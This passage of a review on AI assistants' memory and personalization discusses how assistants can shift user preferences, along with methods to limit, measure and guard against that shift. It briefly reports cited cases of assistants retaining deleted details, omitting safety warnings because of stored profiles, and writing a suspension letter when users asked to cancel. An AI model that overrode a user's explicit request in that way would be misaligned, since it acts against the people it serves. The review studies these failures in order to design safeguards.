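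The researchers tried all three in the simulated news service built by Krueger and colleagues. They treated readers' interests as delicate but allowed the system to cultivate loyalty to the service. Readers' interests drifted more slowly than with ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. The method added less than 15% to the training time. Interests still drifted because the simulated readers grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random articles changed them a little.

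Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if side effects on it are unlikely to do harm, and they accept that their method is safe only when the state is stable. In their example, the articles a user finds most interesting happen to be radicalizing, so a recommender would radicalize the user even with no incentive to do so. Ashton and Franklin's objection applies here too.

A developer who trains an assistant on long simulated conversations could use the frozen version today by scoring each decision with the preferences the user has at the time. The version with a simulated default is harder to use because, like the shift penalty, it needs a trustworthy model of how people change.

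### Limits on total influence

A penalty lets a system buy influence if the points are good enough. Kanwal and Tran propose fixed limits, which no number of points can override. They measure the distance at each step t between a user's preferences under the assistant's policy, π, and under a baseline policy, π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]).

Here θ_t stands for the user's preferences at step t, E for the average over the possible histories, and d for whatever measure of distance the developer chooses. The assistant must then satisfy two conditions:

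Σ_t Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t.

B is a budget for the whole period and δ_max is a cap on each step. Suppose the baseline is no assistant, the cap is 0.3 and the budget is 2.0. The cap lets the assistant serve C three times, raising the user's liking by 0.3. If the assistant then serves only A, the user's liking stays 0.3 above the baseline and the budget runs out in the ninth round. A lasting change keeps using up the budget after the assistant has stopped causing it, even if it is something the user is glad to have learned.

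Kanwal and Tran intend the cap to limit how fast preferences move, but the formula limits how far preferences are from the baseline at each step. It allows a jump of 0.3 in one afternoon just as it allows a drift of 0.3 over a year. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to the change in Δ from one step to the next.

Another problem with the averages is that opposite changes cancel out. If a user is equally likely to come to prefer short answers or long ones by half a point, the formula gives an influence of zero. Developers could avoid this by calculating the distance for each possible history before averaging.

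Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and leave the values of B and δ_max as open research questions. They also require that the user endorse the outcome at the end of the period. Pairing this requirement with a limit on influence makes sense, because an assistant could otherwise influence the user into endorsing the outcome.

Nobody could sensibly train an assistant against these limits yet, but a company could adopt a simpler version as a release rule and hold back any update that shifts users' preferences by more than a preset amount. It would need a reliable way to measure that shift.

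### Measuring the shift in real users

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to study the long-term effects of chatbots. Randomized trials can identify causes, but participants drop out and may behave differently because they know researchers are recording them. Records of ordinary use capture more natural behavior but can't establish causes, and simulated users become unrealistic over long periods. A company can study causes under more natural conditions by randomizing a feature inside its normal product, with users' consent.

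In the basic version of the test, a randomly chosen group uses the assistant without personalization for several months, while a second group uses it with personalization. The assignment has to be random because people who turn memory off themselves probably differ from those who keep it on. At the end, both groups should try the same range of answers before choosing which they prefer.

The company should then ask about preferences outside the assistant, where no text tells people what they like. It could use a plain survey page that shows everyone the same set of finished answers. Asking the same questions at the start and the end shows how each person changed, but the questions can also affect people. One participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot approved of things. Surveying a random half of each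 group only at the end would reveal such an effect.

The order of the options in each comparison should also be random. Suppose 60% of people choose the short answer when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average of 55% is a fairer estimate than either figure, and the ten-point gap shows how much the order matters. Even when the order is random, it can still affect each person's choice, so a company shouldn't store a single choice as a firm preference.

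A comparison of averages would still miss users like Ana and Ben. The company can catch such cases by randomizing the length of the first answers users get. New users have no profile yet, so it could give half of them short answers in the first week and the other half long ones, then let personalization run as usual. If the two groups still want different lengths three months later, the first week had a lasting effect. To see whether personalization made the difference last, the company could run the same test with users of the standard assistant, who would all return to one default length after the first week.

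Before release, developers can run an audit that takes less work. They create pairs of simulated users with identical, fixed tastes, start one user's profile with "prefers short answers" and the other's with "prefers long answers", and count how many conversations pass before the profiles agree. If they never agree, the memory system is failing to correct a wrong initial entry. Because the simulated tastes are fixed, the audit requires no assumptions about how people's tastes change, but it cannot measure those changes.

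### How many people a test needs

Small shifts matter when an assistant has hundreds of millions of users, but they take many people to detect. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation for the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations,

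n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.01 ≈ 1,570.

The test needs about 3,140 people in all to detect a shift that would move a typical user from the middle of the range of preferences to about the 54th percentile. Detecting a shift half that size would require four times as many people, or about 6,270 in each of the two groups.

If 30% of people drop out, the company has to start with about 2,240 in each group. Recruiting more people doesn't help if people leave for different reasons in the two groups, for example if those whose assistant has no memory quit out of annoyance. If people's answers to surveys at the start and end have a correlation of 0.6, adjusting for the first survey cuts the number who need to finish by 36%, to about 1,000 per group.

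Testing whether personalization widens the gap between different starting points requires more participants because it compares two differences. Detecting an extra gap of 0.1 takes four groups of about 3,140 people, or roughly 12,500 in total. Most trials with assistants so far have been much smaller. With 330 people in each group, about the size of the Google DeepMind study of memory and profiles, a single comparison at the end could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.22 or more.

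Companies with large assistants could run such tests now on a tiny fraction of their users. The main drawback is that some people would go without a feature they might like, or spend a week with answers of the wrong length. If 1,570 people in each group finished the test, a measured difference of zero would have a 95% interval of about ±0.07 standard deviations. The company could then rule out an average shift larger than that in the preference tested over that period, but it would need another test for tone, or for users who had kept the assistant for two years.

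## Safeguards in memory controls and interface design

Penalties and influence budgets require an estimate of how a user's preferences move, which nobody can yet make reliably. Memory controls don't. A company can decide what its software stores, how long an entry lasts and what the user sees, without predicting anyone's tastes. Suppose the system writes this line in March:

"Prefers short answers (inferred, three chats, March)"

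The words in brackets mark the line as a guess. In the design that follows, the system checks the guess in June and drops it.

### Asking before storing

As Zaman and Hoque point out, OpenAI's memory FAQ told users in early 2026 that they controlled what ChatGPT remembers, although ChatGPT had written most entries without a request. An obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask before it stores a preference. After the third hurried chat, it could write, "I've kept these answers short. Should I continue for a few months, or only today?" If the user ignores the question, the system stores nothing. Our user picks "a few months", so the system stores the entry but keeps the label "inferred", because the system suggested the idea and the user may simply have gone along with it.

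Models do not reliably notice when they should ask the user a question. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (Li, Yao and Zheng, 2026) tested four models on 70 scenarios in which the right action was to save something, use it once, check a fact elsewhere or ask the user. For example, "Use APA for this report" applies only to one report, while "Make it like last time" calls for a question if several earlier documents fit. In the twelve scenarios that called for a question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked in six to eight, depending on the prompt, and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B asked in at most four. A company would do better to have its software require the user's confirmation before saving any inferred preference permanently.

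Asking users about everything would soon annoy them. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), an interview study on AI companions, recommends standing agreements and limits on topics, with only occasional questions. In *What should AI forget?* (2026), Xu, Ding and colleagues built a version of this called FENCE. They collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an AI something and later wanted it forgotten, and sorted the information into 15 categories. A FENCE user selects categories once, and the software then keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. The assistant can still use the information during that conversation.

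Fifteen people compared FENCE with deleting memories afterwards and described FENCE as more usable and trustworthy. All of them had previously wanted an AI not to keep something, so they were probably more interested in such controls than most users. FENCE's categories cover disclosures that people regret, such as moments of emotional vulnerability. They would not block a preference for short answers, so a company would need a separate rule for habits.

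Dash and colleagues proposed a tool called Attribution Shield alongside their memory audit. Before the user sends a message, a model predicts what ChatGPT would store from it, warns the user if that information looks sensitive, and suggests a less personal wording. For example, it suggests replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 real queries. One version was fine-tuned, and the other learned from examples in its prompt. GPT-4o judged that 94% of the fine-tuned version's rewordings and all of the other version's rewordings revealed less about the user. Two of the researchers judged that the answers stayed useful in 87% and 91% of cases, respectively. The tool wasn't tested with users. It also wouldn't have helped our user, who never wrote anything sensitive, because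 the system guessed the preference from what the user didn't say.

### Recording the source, date and context

A memory page could separate what the user said from what the system guessed, and link each guess to the chats it came from. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) recommends this separation, and also recommends separating temporary states from recurring preferences.

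Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, tested something similar with 18 regular ChatGPT users. Their tool, the Reflective Layer, extracted facts from each person's chat history, inferred traits from those facts and linked each trait to the original messages. Participants rated 77% of 215 inferences as accurate and another 10% as both inaccurate and uncomfortable. One participant found that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request, and wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." Users can spot that mistake quickly if they can open the original message, but if they see only a line such as "often asks about divorce law", they have to guess where it came from.

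Context also limits where a preference applies. In *Promptile*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 1,445 prompts from nine experienced ChatGPT users and found that many preferences, such as "Make this simple enough for a primary school student", made sense only next to the answer that had prompted them. Their system therefore stores each preference with the task it came from and lets users inspect and adapt it before reusing it. Our user's entry could carry the note "quick questions between meetings", which would give the assistant a reason to ignore the preference when the user asks about a mortgage on a Sunday.

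The strength of a preference is also worth recording. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that when people repeated comparisons in which they had slightly preferred one answer, they favoured the same answer again in only 17 of 29 cases. A system that creates a lasting entry from one slight preference is therefore probably storing noise.

The most useful extra field in a memory entry would record what the user had been shown. If a user turned down a long answer in each of three chats, that is decent evidence that they prefer short ones, but three chats without any long answers are almost no evidence. The system can easily distinguish these cases because it wrote the answers. Such labels don't make a guess correct, and many users will never open the memory page, but the software can still use the labels to decide which entries expire.

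### Expiry and the June check

*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) tracked 1,554 sustained interests in records of people's online activity. People kept returning to the same category in 77% of cases, and their interest faded in 13%. If preferences about an assistant's answers are similarly lasting, a single expiry date for all memory entries would delete many that are still accurate. But some of the 77% may reflect recommendations, since a platform that recommends more of what people clicked on last month helps to bring them back.

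If a memory system extends an entry's expiry date each time it uses the entry, "prefers short answers" will be renewed whenever the assistant gives a short answer, even if the user's preference has changed. The expiry date should instead depend on the last independent evidence of the preference, such as an unprompted request or a choice between two visible options.

Old memory entries can harm an assistant's performance after a user changes their mind. *TEPA* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which preferences reversed. An agent that only ever added memories succeeded 13.8% of the time after a full reversal, compared with 83.7% for an agent with no memory. An agent that let the newest entry override older ones did better, but still worse overall than the agent with no memory. The full TEPA system, which also tests new entries and withdraws old ones, did about as well as the agent with no memory.

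Asking our user in June whether they still like short answers would reveal little. A better check would be to give fuller answers for a week, then answer a few questions at both lengths, in random order, and let the user choose. If the user picks the longer answer in two cases out of three, the system drops the line, but it doesn't write "prefers long answers", because that would be another guess from very little evidence. If the user ignores the check, the line also lapses, because the user's silence helped create it.

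Asking a user to confirm each of 100 stored preferences every three months would mean 400 questions a year. It makes more sense to check only the inferred entries that affect many answers and let the other guesses expire without asking. Facts the user stated deliberately, such as a nut allergy, shouldn't expire because the user missed a notification. Expiry also can't undo a taste that has already formed. If three months of short answers have changed what the user likes, they may choose short answers again at the next check, and the entry will stay.

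### Putting the current request first

In April, our user asks for a full explanation of a rental contract. The assistant should give one, whatever its memory contains. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice assistant in which current requests outrank stored preferences, and stated preferences outrank inferred ones. The software also can't automatically restore a preference that the user has rejected. Without that rule, a background process could reread the March chats after the June check and write the same line again.

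In a study with 19 people, *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) reports that the agent's learned preferences worked less well than those users restated in the session. The participants were acting out preferences for the study, but the finding is another reason to trust the current request. Following the current request would also have prevented the lock-in that Yang found, where an assistant wrote a suspension letter for people who had asked to cancel. There should be an exception for people who want to limit their own later requests, like the programmer who told an assistant to refuse requests for complete code. They could mark an instruction to hold until they remove it.

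Some memory conflicts cannot be resolved automatically, so the system has to show them to the user. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) collects 541 such conflicts, including 121 in which a person repeatedly takes up and drops a habit. Xu and colleagues describe Semantic Commit, a tool that helps people update stored information and resolve conflicts as their intentions change. For tasks with several steps, *MAESTRO* (2026) tracks the user's requests, detects when a new one clashes with an earlier choice, and suggests going back to the step where the clash began. Someone who picked a cheap district and now wants a hotel by the sea could then change the district, instead of getting a list of hotels that ignores one of those wishes.

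A priority rule doesn't help when the current request doesn't mention the preference. The user who asks where to put a generator says nothing about length, so the stored preference for short answers still applies and the answer may omit the carbon monoxide warning. Cahyono tested two remedies. One was an instruction never to leave out information that could change the user's decision, and to mention any omitted details. In the other, the model listed the points the user must know, then saw the profile and wrote a simple answer that included them. The memory described an anxious user who liked short answers, and the user also asked the model to keep it simple. The table shows how often answers lacked a critical item.

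| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Must-know points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

With the instruction, only 2% to 8% of answers left something out without noting it. But the instruction mostly made models disclose gaps, while listing the points first restored more of the content in four of the five models. It also made models less likely to choose for the user on questions that depend on personal priorities. DeepSeek chose for the user in 15% of answers instead of 60%. The method requires one extra call to the model and is the best-tested safeguard in this group, although two other models graded the answers.

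### Viewing, editing and switching off

A memory-editing page is useful only if it shows what the system uses. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two users with unusual personal details that an assistant could learn only from their accounts. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% fewer details than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some details. Two invented users are too few to give a precise rate for each product, but the audit shows that an assistant can retain details even when its memory page is empty.

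Correcting a stored preference can also fail to change the assistant's answers. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested whether agents followed users' preferences about how to interact with them. Three common memory systems scored about 50%, the same as having no memory. In one case, all four of the systems compared had stored the user's objection, but only one passed it to the model. A user could therefore replace "prefers short answers" with "likes detail" and notice no difference. A preview showing answers to the same question before and after the edit would help.

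Exports need the labels too, so that another company's assistant doesn't mistake a guess for a request.

Switching memory off stops new entries from accumulating, but the user also loses the useful ones. Temporary chats are more selective, though Xu and colleagues point out that users have to choose one before they start typing. A switch for each entry, with a "not in this chat" option, would suit most cases better. None of these controls is likely to restore preferences that personalization has already changed.

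### Showing what else is possible

Because users can't ask for an answer they have never imagined, the assistant could occasionally show a second version that ignores the profile, and store only the user's choice. In the study of ChatGPT memories, even when the instructions allowed memory only where it would clearly improve the answer, people preferred the version with memory 43.3% of the time and the one without it 40.6% of the time. This suggests that an answer that ignores the profile needn't be worse.

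If the assistant shows a second version of one answer in 20, a user who gets 300 answers over two months would see 15 pairs. If they picked the longer answer in ten of those pairs, the 95% confidence interval for how often they prefer longer answers would run from about 38% to 88%. Fifteen pairs can therefore be enough to detect a badly wrong memory entry, but not to confirm a slight preference. Users may also misjudge a pair at first glance, because they can't tell how useful some answers are until they act on them.

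Other interfaces show how an answer could vary. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) describes a writing tool that produces 30 versions of a text and finds where they differ most inside the model. It then gives the writer up to three sliders, with labels such as "formality" or "urgency". Sixteen people revised texts with the sliders and with written prompts. Median mental demand on a seven-point scale was 2 with the sliders and 5 with prompts, and a task took 3.2 minutes with the sliders instead of 5.7. Participants felt about equally successful with both. Eleven preferred the sliders overall and five preferred prompts, a split that could be due to chance.

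All 16 participants said the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 wouldn't have thought to ask for them. Sometimes a slider clearly helped people identify a preference they already had. One person wanted a message to have "more seriousness" and recognized the formality slider as what they meant. Others may have wanted vivid prose only because a slider offered it. Everyone saw the same sliders for the four shared tasks, so the study can't distinguish preferences the sliders revealed from those they created. A company could test this by giving some users a slider for formality and others one for warmth, then checking later what each group asks for.

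Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, tried a broader approach with 12 people. Their tool builds small applications, such as a trip planner, and marks decisions the user might want to change, adding a question or alternatives to each. Participants acted on 139 of 330 marks. They said that 63% of the preferences they rated had emerged from seeing a mark, and that they already had the rest in mind. They found the marks they ignored almost as useful as those they used, partly because seeing an alternative confirmed that they liked what they had. Eight of the 12 had some training in design or web development, so other users may have less patience for the marks.

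### Lessons from product configurators

The car and suit experiments give a company good reason to vary the order of the questions in a setup questionnaire, so that the length question doesn't always come last, after a long list of tones. The company should take as much care with the preset answer, because short answers cost less to produce and preselecting "short" saves it money on every user who doesn't change the setting. It could preselect nothing, or vary the default and not treat an unchanged setting as evidence of what the user prefers.

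The settings page should explain a choice before asking about it, because "How long should answers be?" means little to someone who hasn't compared answers of different lengths. The page could show the generator question answered at two lengths and point out which warning the shorter answer lacks. The system could also ask about preferences in two formats, since people in the insurance experiment built more moderate policies when they set each attribute separately. If a user's setting conflicts with their choice between whole answers, the system should store neither as a firm preference.

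### Objections, and what each safeguard costs

Kim and colleagues note that users seldom modify their software even when they easily could, and repeated prompts don't help much. Participants in their study acted on 24% of marks when first shown them, but on only 13% to 15% when a mark they had passed over reappeared. *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) warns that more control can mean more mental effort and privacy fatigue, although its participants found current controls far from sufficient. Safeguards that protect users who do nothing, such as automatic expiry, are therefore the most likely to work.

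Asking about a preference can also shape it. A quarterly question about length could make users care more about length, as happened with the attributes in Häubl and Murray's shopping tool. Sliders are also limited because they come from differences between the model's own drafts. If every draft leaves out the counterargument, no slider will offer to add it. Randomizing the selection and order of questions can reveal these effects, but every question will still draw attention to something.

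Finally, a visible profile can act as a label that users adopt, as targeted ads did. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants compared the inferences to "a lens or a prism back into my own life". The participant may have gained real insight or may have been adopting a plausible description. Profiles might reduce this risk by describing events ("Short answers in three chats in March") instead of the person ("You like to keep things short"). Nobody has tested whether the difference matters here, but describing events has no downside.

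The effects in the table are estimates, because no study has compared these safeguards with one another or tested whether they reduce changes in users' tastes.

| Safeguard | Cost | Likely effect | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking before storing | Low for the company, some interruption | Moderate; stops many wrong guesses | People agree to suggestions without much thought |
| Source, date and context | Low | Small alone, but expiry and priority rules depend on it | Few people read the labels |
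| Expiry of inferred entries | Low; some useful entries lost | Moderate to large; protects passive users | Can't reverse a taste already formed |
| Priority for current requests | Low | Large when the user asks for something different | No help when the user doesn't ask |
| Must-know points first | One extra model call | Large for missing warnings | Doesn't correct the profile |
| Viewing, editing, export and switching off | Moderate, since deletion has to reach every store | Large for the few who use them | Most people won't |
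| Attribution Shield | Moderate; an extra step for each flagged message | Moderate for privacy, small for preferences | Misses guesses based on behaviour |
| Options from outside the profile | Moderate; extra answers to produce and read | Potentially large; gives people something to compare | Brief exposure may not be enough |
| Sliders and marked alternatives | Moderate to high | Moderate; helps people who can't name what they want | The designer or model chooses what to show |
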